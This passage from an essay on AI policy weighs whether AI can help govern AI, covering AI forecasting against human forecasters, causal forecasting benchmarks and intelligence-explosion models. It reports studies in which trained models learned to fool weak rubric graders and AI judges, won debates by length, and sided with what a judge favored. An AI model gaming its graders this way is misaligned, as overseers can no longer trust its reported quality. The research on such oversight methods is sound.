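The disputes over values are mixed up with disputes over facts. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the industry group NetChoice objects that audits could expose trade secrets, while safety groups think it riskier to go without auditors. Automated inspections might shrink this disagreement. In an interview for Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss inspections of this kind that would verify compliance without revealing confidential information. But even people who agreed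 on the risk of a leak and the risk of a disaster could disagree about how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

President Trump has written that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A forecaster could estimate the probability of that prediction. No forecast could refute Sara Jacobs' view that "no industry gets to police itself", because it is a principle.

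Elections produce numbers overnight, but those numbers may not show which AI policies voters consent to. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read the results as an apparent mandate to address AI but say it is still unclear what form the effort will take. Because the poll combined AI and data centers, a voter angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as a voter afraid of dangerous models, though only the second voter's concern is relevant to outside testing.

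### The argument from scarce feedback

Wei Dai's reason for doubting AI in philosophy and strategy also applies to the harder of these tasks. With current training methods, AI learns much less from each example than people do and makes up for it with an enormous number of examples, so it falls behind where data and feedback are scarce.

Feedback on policy is scarce. If each of the world's roughly 200 national governments passed a testing law and reported the results five years later, a developer would have about 200 outcomes to train on, all of them old and many disputed. A training run in programming can produce tens of thousands of reliable outcomes in an afternoon.

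In an interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag behind its skill in coding, math and science. If Dai is right about the cause, the lag isn't inevitable, because developers might find training methods that need far fewer examples. But such methods would probably also speed up AI research, so they might not narrow the gap.

Finnveden makes a similar distinction between AI that helps people understand and predict the world and AI that helps them build new technology. His examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. He thinks building typically has better feedback, is easier to describe with precise mathematical models, divides more neatly into specialties, and is less political, though he grants that all four differences have exceptions. Only one of the four is about feedback,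 so better feedback would not remove the whole disadvantage for understanding. An analyst who had reliable data on the effects of a trade deal would still have to combine economics, law and military affairs, and correct for political bias.

Forecasting belongs on the understanding side of Finnveden's line, even though it is easy to score. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect automated research to improve forecasting tools without severe ground-truth problems, which fits the scores AI forecasters have been achieving. Their hardest case is conceptual research, which aims to clarify ideas. They note that people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a clarification is "actually clarifying rather than just satisfying". A model rewarded for answers that people found helpful might learn to be persuasive instead of right.

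Lawmakers do conceptual research too, usually when they write definitions. WLRN describes a planned bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. It is unclear whether this covers a model that outperforms most mathematicians but can't reliably read a clock. A model could propose ten neater definitions, but each might seem adequate to a committee until somebody tried to apply it.

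Training AI to forecast also gets harder as the events get further away. Finnveden imagines AI systems that write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, answer them, and mark the answers a day later. For events one to twelve months away, he expects less data, though enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year, he expects no ground truth to train on, and the main effects of a testing law take longer than that to appear. He suggests training a model only on documents from before some past date and asking it what happened next. This would supply more long-range questions, but history doesn't show what would have followed from the policies that governments rejected.

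Scarce feedback is a reason to think that AI will be worse at strategy than at programming. It doesn't show that AI will be worse at strategy than human advisers, who also get little feedback on long-range strategy and many of whom never learn whether their advice was good. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think most tools can become fairly useful by relying on the generally sensible judgment of existing models. They expect the lack of ground truth to matter when developers try to make the tools very good. If they are right, these tools could be useful even if AI improves faster at engineering.

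### Substitutes for ground truth

Researchers have proposed several ways to train or check AI on questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as breaking a question into parts that somebody can check. "Should we require outside testing?" has several such parts: how often testers find deliberately planted flaws, how long a review takes, and how many harmless models fail. Finnveden hopes that people could then distrust an AI's unsupported claims but accept its claims when they had spot-checked parts of the supporting argument.

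For training, developers turn the parts into a *rubric*, a list of marking criteria like those in the Tencent and Fudan study, and give each criterion a weight. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria that an AI checker marks as met, divided by the total weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, cites another case in which rubrics and automatic checks worked better together than either did alone.

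In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics work when a model trains against them. They trained small models on medical and science questions and had three stronger AI judges review the results. With a weak checker, the model increasingly learned to fool it. Early in the medical training, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

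Even with the stronger checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the model before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and worse overall. Many of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and fewer penalized it for being wrong. A policy memo could fail in the same way, by mentioning every affected group and every risk but still making a bad recommendation. Breaking a question into parts does not show which parts are missing or how much each should count.

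Developers can also collect expert judgments. Finnveden suggests training models on feedback from expert forecasters, policy analysts and AI strategy researchers. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want people to start collecting examples of wise decisions and recording researchers' internal discussions now, because this work happens at human speed and AI may not be able to accelerate it later. For the same reason, they expect human judgment to become disproportionately expensive as AI automates the rest of research, which would make feedback scarce again.

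The experts would not always agree, either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with each other, which was far from perfect. Those questions were about medicine and science. On a testing law, the experts' answers would depend heavily on whether the developer had recruited them from NetChoice or from a safety group.

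A third approach, *debate*, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human or AI judge. Its inventors assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so the judge would tend to side with the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Questioning a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did not help. Debate also did not consistently improve the accuracy of AI judges weaker than the debaters.

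Debate has also helped people assess controversial claims about Covid-19, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), although the researchers used only claims that they could verify as true or false. Rhetoric wins support in politics, as accuracy does, and it also sways people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. When one side used padding, jargon, fallacies or a strong early framing, judgments moved toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique also swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

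The best evidence for using debate in training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's solution, the model learned to fool it, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic could attack each solution first, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded using the correct answers. But the researchers had to limit the critic's length, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing more. They could tell which judgments were wrong only because the problems had known answers. A developer training a model on policy analysis might not notice that the critic was winning by length.

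Debate may also become less effective when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports an earlier finding that debate had the highest success rate of the oversight methods in one comparison, but that every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. A stronger AI could replace the human judge, but that AI would also need to be checked. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry that small errors in the first judges could compound in the systems those judges help train.

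Researchers can't measure whether debate works for questions of value. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had AI models debate moral dilemmas and contested opinions before a judge. Models that could choose a side tended to pick the one they had been told the judge would favor, even if they had earlier taken the opposite view. The judge ruled more often for models defending their earlier view, but another AI that compared the arguments directly rated those *against* the model's earlier view as better. The researchers had no agreed answers to show them which judge to trust, as they would have had for a mathematics problem.

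## What does the success of AI forecasters show?

Forecasting is the clearest example of a skill that governments need and anyone can score. AI was clearly worse than the best human forecasters in 2025 and roughly matched them in 2026. That would be surprising if premise 2 held for all the work of governing.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6. If the event happens, the first scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the second scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, so the first does better. If it does not happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the second, more cautious forecaster does better. A forecaster's overall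 score is the average over many questions.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying 0.7. Saying 1 gives a worse expected score of 0.30, and saying 0.5 gives 0.25, which is also worse. This makes the score useful for training, because a model can't improve its long-run average by sounding more confident than it should, as it often can with human graders.

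*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On the later events, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always giving the overall share of events that happened would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only slightly better. The best AI forecasters now search the news and combine answers from several models, so this result mostly shows how little a model can predict from memory.

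### Training on outcomes and prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability". Every well-written question eventually has an answer, but the answer depends partly on luck. For example, the right forecast for rolling a six with a fair die is 1/6, but if the die comes up six, a forecast of 100% gets a better reward than one of 1/6. The luck averages out only over many questions.

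Levy measured the damage with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for coming close to the correct answer. For another, Levy turned the correct answer into a probability, so that 30 became a 30% chance of "yes", and based the reward on a random draw. The first model got about 75% of the problems right. The second got about 65%, slightly less than a model trained only to format its answers correctly. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy has since noted that a flaw in the training method, discovered by other researchers, weakened the results on real outcomes.

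Developers can instead reward a model for matching the market price. On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The price is available immediately and is much less random than a single outcome. After training on prices for 512 Polymarket questions, Levy's small models agreed with the market more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But prices contain the traders' mistakes. Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes the choice between outcomes and prices as trading variance for bias. Most questions that a ministry would ask also have no market price, because nobody trades on them.

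Others have had more success training models on outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained another on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it research each question using only information published before its cutoff date. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is too small to matter much, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

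### The record against human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run five tournaments that compare a team of AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
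| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.3 means about 1% less.

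In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked its team of ten bots by their scores on the questions the Pros had not answered, to avoid choosing bots that were merely lucky. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

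Nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot, according to Metaculus, although individual rankings depend more on luck than the team result does. The Pro team also had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, runs a separate benchmark called ForecastBench. It compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress. It extrapolated that AI would match them in November.

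Parity seems to have come sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above them on the market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. The institute cautioned that its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

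On September 5, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and AI. In the spring, the best AI had come third. During the summer competition, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system, and that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than stringent comparisons.

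### Has AI really caught up?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally improve their accuracy. The institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

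This objection is serious for ForecastBench but much weaker for the spring Metaculus tournament, where the Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same months and could discuss them. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and cited the Pros' large leads, which came from the 2024 and 2025 tournaments.

Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, which suggests that it was mostly copying them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalyzed 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the institute's own basic models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged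 would have earned about 70.9.

The human forecasters had the market price too, so copying it doesn't explain why AI caught up with them. Both Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored about five points above a forecast that just copied the price. Copying the price also wouldn't make anyone money, yet the Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. He is one exceptional winner, and Alexander thinks such profits depend partly on how fast AI can search hundreds of markets for mistakes. Still, they are hard to explain without some forecasting skill.

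How well AI forecasts without a prediction-market price to start from matters more to governments. The figures for the basic models are discouraging, but those models also had no access to news. AI matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's data questions, which have no market price, in May, two months before the result on market questions. However, AI's ability to look up data helps most on these data questions. Good Judgment says it hasn't found AI equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, who ask about less well-documented problems, but it gives no figures and concedes that the sample is small.

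Finally, Dominus calculated that chance alone could make about two of the 527 entries appear to beat the market price significantly. Two did, Cassi's AI system and the superforecasters. After a correction for the number of tests, neither the AI system nor the superforecasters had demonstrably beaten it. Dominus still thinks their uncorrected results are worth reporting, because other people had singled out both beforehand.

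Overall, the evidence suggests that the best AI systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, but it doesn't yet show that AI is better.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that much of what happens is random and that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

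The prediction has held up so far. It allows for parity, and the spring Metaculus tournament, the best test involving a team, ended with the Pros slightly ahead. The Metaculus Cup isn't a clean test, because its entrants weren't all trained forecasters and its questions ranged well beyond geopolitics. But if people are near the limit, AI's scores should soon level off. Alexander expected that we would have a good idea of whether they will after about a year, and a decisive answer after two.

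In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, from August 2026, Alexander put the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at forecasting at about 70%. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who had coauthored a 2010 study in which prediction markets improved on simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Alexander argued that sports leagues deliberately use salary caps and draft systems to keep games hard to predict. On his figures, good sports forecasts beat guessing 50% every time by 0.04 Brier points, while the Metaculus Pros beat it by 0.13. This shows that world events are more predictable than sports, but not how much AI could improve on the Pros.

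The wording may also become hard to apply. Top human forecasters already use AI for research. If an AI research assistant counts as a simple automated tool, AI working alone would have to beat people who use much the same AI.

Even if the prediction holds, parity would matter because AI forecasts are cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For the price of three human forecasts a year, an agency could buy thousands of AI forecasts, if its officials wanted them.

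### Would a policy work?

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know what will happen under each option. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), published after he talked to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, treats this kind of conditional forecasting as one of the main problems left in the field.

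A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a serious AI incident in 2028 if Congress requires outside testing of AI models. If Congress doesn't pass such a law, nobody can score the forecast. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, seemingly because they had not fully learned the concept. The researchers thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were working on a new benchmark.

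Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because the circumstances that lead to a law may also affect its apparent results. Suppose the next few years are equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and Congress is more likely to act in a dangerous period:

| | Dangerous period | Calm period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a serious incident with the law | 30% | 5% |
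| Chance of a serious incident without it | 40% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk in both periods. But a perfect conditional forecaster would give a 25% chance of an incident if the law passes and only 16% if it does not, because Congress mostly passes the law in dangerous periods. A legislator who mistook those numbers for the law's effects would vote against it. The legislator needs a *causal forecast*, which estimates what would happen if Congress passed or rejected the law in the same circumstances. On the figures above, the chance of an incident would be 17.5% with the law and 25% without it.

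Alexander suggests that AI could build causal forecasts out of many conditional ones, by comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each one would be an absurd task for a person but feasible for AI. At least one company tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also requires the forecaster to include every important circumstance, and nobody can be sure they have.

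Researchers can test causal forecasts in a game because they can replay it from the same point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers save a game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and let the computer play on. Forecasters read a report on the game as it was when saved and predict what happens after the change. The researchers can then check the predictions against the resumed game, which they couldn't do for a hypothetical change to real history.

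The largest results of this kind come from *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models on the same game. Most models predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but nearly all got the size badly wrong. The benchmark gives a score of 1 for predicting every effect exactly and 0 for predicting no effect. If a change adds 10 units of trade and a model predicts 25, the error of 15 is one and a half times the real effect, and the score is −0.5. In the basic version of the test, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. The models reacted about as strongly to meaningless changes as to real ones.

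An adviser with these faults might correctly tell a minister that a subsidy will raise employment, but exaggerate the rise so much that the subsidy looks worth its cost when it isn't. The weakness doesn't seem permanent, though. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol some tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score on effect sizes rose from −0.60 to +0.13. But a real economy is much more complex than the game, and nobody has a reliable manual for it.

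Outside games, researchers have to estimate the correct answer. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test in which AI models and 12 people predicted the effects of five policy changes on the crowdsourced fact-checking system of Weibo, a Chinese social network. To measure each change's effect, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without it. They counted any difference of up to 20% as no change, a threshold they chose after seeing how it would divide the answers. These choices are reasonable, but with a different model or threshold, some predictions scored as right would have been scored as wrong. A developer who trained AI on such answers would be teaching it to match the statistical model's estimates.

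### Growth that stops, and distant futures

Policies often take years to show their effects, and forecasts are less accurate for more distant events. In ForecastBench-Sim, models' average Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Guessing 50% every time would have scored better at 210 turns.

More capable models don't always forecast better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to predict quantities that grow faster and faster, then may suddenly stop, such as cases in an epidemic. In a test using American measles records from 1928 to 1962, models that did better on general benchmarks were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate 20 weeks ahead. They raised the top of their predicted range to follow the growth, so they were far off when the outbreak peaked. The same pattern appeared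 in tests on house prices before the 2008 crash and on hyperinflation.

Telling the models what the numbers represented solved the problem for Covid-19 but not for hyperinflation. In its forecasts of 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but still extended the trend. Its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

This failure doesn't show up on ordinary yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a model whose forecast ranges up to 5,000 and one whose forecast ranges up to 5 million may both answer 80% and get the same Brier score, even though one forecast would be much more useful to a health ministry ordering hospital beds. In the simulated game, more capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions but worse when the researchers scored the whole range of their predictions. The institute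 planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

AI progress is a trend of this kind that has not yet stopped, and forecasters have made the opposite mistake about it. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. Some experts regard these failures as a single piece of bad luck, because different AI skills tend to improve together. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical frequencies, fails for AI, where a theory about the effects of more computing power has worked better. Either way, anyone who wants to govern AI should be cautious about the forecasts they need most. Alexander had earlier asked two AI systems for the probability of a treaty between the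 United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on data centers. They answered 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems are reliable.

There is hardly any evidence on how well AI can forecast decades ahead. Alexander mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but the forecasters were people. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that the ForecastBench questions resolved by then skewed toward the shortest horizons. A forecaster at the AI startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

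### Where this leaves premise 2

AI's success at forecasting counts against the broad version of premise 2. Predicting events is part of governing, and AI roughly matched top forecasters about a year after it earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. The two standards aren't equivalent, but the delay is much shorter than one would expect if AI could hardly learn the skills of governing.

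The same record supports premise 1. AI caught up on questions that quickly get an undisputed answer, and the weaknesses researchers have found are mostly on questions that get one late or never. Forecasting therefore includes both checkable and uncheckable work, the same division that premise 2 draws between building AI and governing it. A government can now get a cheap and fairly reliable estimate of whether a bill will pass, but not of how much good it would do.

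That division could move, because developers can replay games to get as many causal questions with known answers as they want, and a model trained on them might learn to judge effects in general. Li and colleagues found that models' overall scores in their game correlated with the models' scores on real forecasting questions at 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison covered only four to six models. If training in games improved conditional forecasts about real policies, premise 2 would lose much of its remaining force. The institute's new benchmark could be an early test of whether it does.

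## Does faster AI research widen the gap, or does governance speed up too?

If AI learned to judge the effects of policies as well as it now predicts events, officials would know sooner what to do. But they would still have to consult the public, bargain, vote, hire inspectors and defend the result in court. How much faster they could govern would therefore depend more on what share of their work is analysis than on how fast the analysis becomes.

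### Steps that AI doesn't shorten

Two hypothetical projects each take 24 months. A safety rule needs 6 months of analysis and drafting and 18 months of consultation, negotiation, votes and lawsuits. An engineering project at an AI laboratory needs 18 months of work that software can check and 6 months of other work. Suppose AI makes the analysis and the checkable engineering ten times faster.

| | Before | After | With infinitely fast AI |
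|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | 6 + 18 = 24 months | 0.6 + 18 = 18.6 months | 18 months |
| Engineering project | 18 + 6 = 24 months | 1.8 + 6 = 7.8 months | 6 months |

If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

The rule arrives sooner, so governance has improved if we measure delay. But the laboratory now finishes about 2.4 projects in the time it takes to make a rule, up from one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of what can happen in the meantime. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also make models more capable by using more computing power when the models run, which may make those thresholds less useful.

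The calculation treats the 18 months as fixed, but legislators and agencies chose many of those steps. If they halved the 18 months and used no AI, the rule would take 15 months, compared with 18.6 months with AI alone. Doing both would reduce the total to 9.6 months. Procedural reform could therefore matter more than better drafting tools, although it has a drawback, since some of the delay exists so that people affected by a rule can object to it.

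Faster drafting by an agency's lawyers might also increase its capacity without reducing delay. Consultations on different rules can run during the same months, so the agency might have more rules under way at once, even if each still takes 18.6 months. This works only where the slow steps consist of waiting, because steps that take up people's attention, such as debates in a legislature, can't overlap as easily.

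### How fast would capacity have to grow?

A simple growth model can represent how much governing gets done as well as how fast. The share of needs met is capacity divided by need. Suppose need doubles every year and capacity grows by 20% a year. After three years, the share falls to (1.2/2)³, or about 22%, of its starting level. If capacity grows by 40% a year instead, the share falls to (1.4/2)³, or about 34%.

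The table applies this to an invented government that starts with 100 units of need and the capacity to meet 50. After three years, the need has grown to 800 units.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Capacity after three years | Share of needs met | Shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86 | 11% | 714 | The gap widens |
| 40% | 137 | 17% | 663 | The gap widens a little more slowly |
| 100% | 400 | 50% | 400 | The share holds steady, but the shortfall is eight times as large |
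| 147% | 750 | 94% | 50 | The shortfall ends where it began |
| 152% | 800 | 100% | 0 | The gap closes |

Slowing the gap's growth, stopping it and closing the gap are therefore very different goals. Few governments have doubled the growth rate of their competence, and here doing so barely changes the shortfall. It still helps a lot, because the government growing at 40% meets 51 more units of need in the third year than the one growing at 20%, which is more than it could meet in total at the start. Closing the gap is probably too much to promise, but a program isn't a failure just because it only slows the gap's growth.

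The result depends heavily on how fast need grows. If need grew by 30% a year, a government whose capacity grew by 40% would go from meeting 50% of needs to meeting 62%. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the model can't be used to forecast anything. It does show that people who disagree about whether governments can keep up may really disagree about how fast need is growing.

### How much does AI speed up its own development?

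Premise 3 holds that AI's help with AI research adds to the speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this feedback by multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, AI progress can keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. The rough estimates are 1 for the return to research effort and 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, so the third elasticity would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

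Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would have to make research about 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its models had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the models gained about 16 points. That is 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

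A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up research. Suppose a 10% improvement in algorithms makes AI helpful enough to produce a further 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The improvements level off at a total of 20%. In this invented example, feedback doubles the progress without an explosion, which may be enough to widen the gap.

Others expect stronger feedback once AI can do all of the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI software was improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. In their model, that is enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, though they expected the acceleration to be slowed by a fixed supply of computing power and the months it takes to train each new model. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate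 on the gains from today's partial automation, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

Laboratories also have steps that AI doesn't shorten. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls only to 55% of what it was, and no further improvement to the same process can bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can help with the neglected part. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures.

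Adding more AI researchers may not help much either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a project can use a sudden influx of researchers only if someone has found a way to divide the work. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand agents may be little faster than ten. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly accepts that AI tools are already transforming research jobs but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff.

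These bottlenecks can narrow the gap between laboratories and governments. If AI could not speed up 12 months of the engineering project, rather than 6, the project would take 13.2 months, and the laboratory would finish 1.4 projects per rule instead of 2.4. The laboratory would still pull ahead, as it will whenever AI can speed up a larger share of its work than of the government's.

### What the models assume about institutions

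Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration more likely in narrow, easily checked work than across the whole economy, but their model has no variable for governance. When they discuss the consequences, they say only that regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures might lag behind. Faster governance would not solve another problem they warn about, which is that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power that they could use to capture institutions.

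*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast. While AI's contribution is small, this hardly affects the total. Once it rivals the human contribution, total research effort starts growing at something close to AI's rate. The argument assumes that AI can replace human researchers, that its growth continues after it catches up with them, and that new discoveries don't become too much harder to find. If one of these assumptions were partly wrong, a decade might bring 40 years of progress instead of 100, which would still strain institutions built for the old pace.

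"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" supports its claim that institutions would struggle more with examples than with a model. In one, the events of the last century happen ten times faster, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

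The example speeds up the Soviet leaders as well as the technology. If technology alone had accelerated, Khrushchev would have needed as long as Kennedy to think, and the crisis might have lasted nearly as long as it did. The more likely danger is that crises would come more often and overlap. Deadlines would get shorter mainly where machines made the decisions, or where a rival's new weapon would be ready within weeks.

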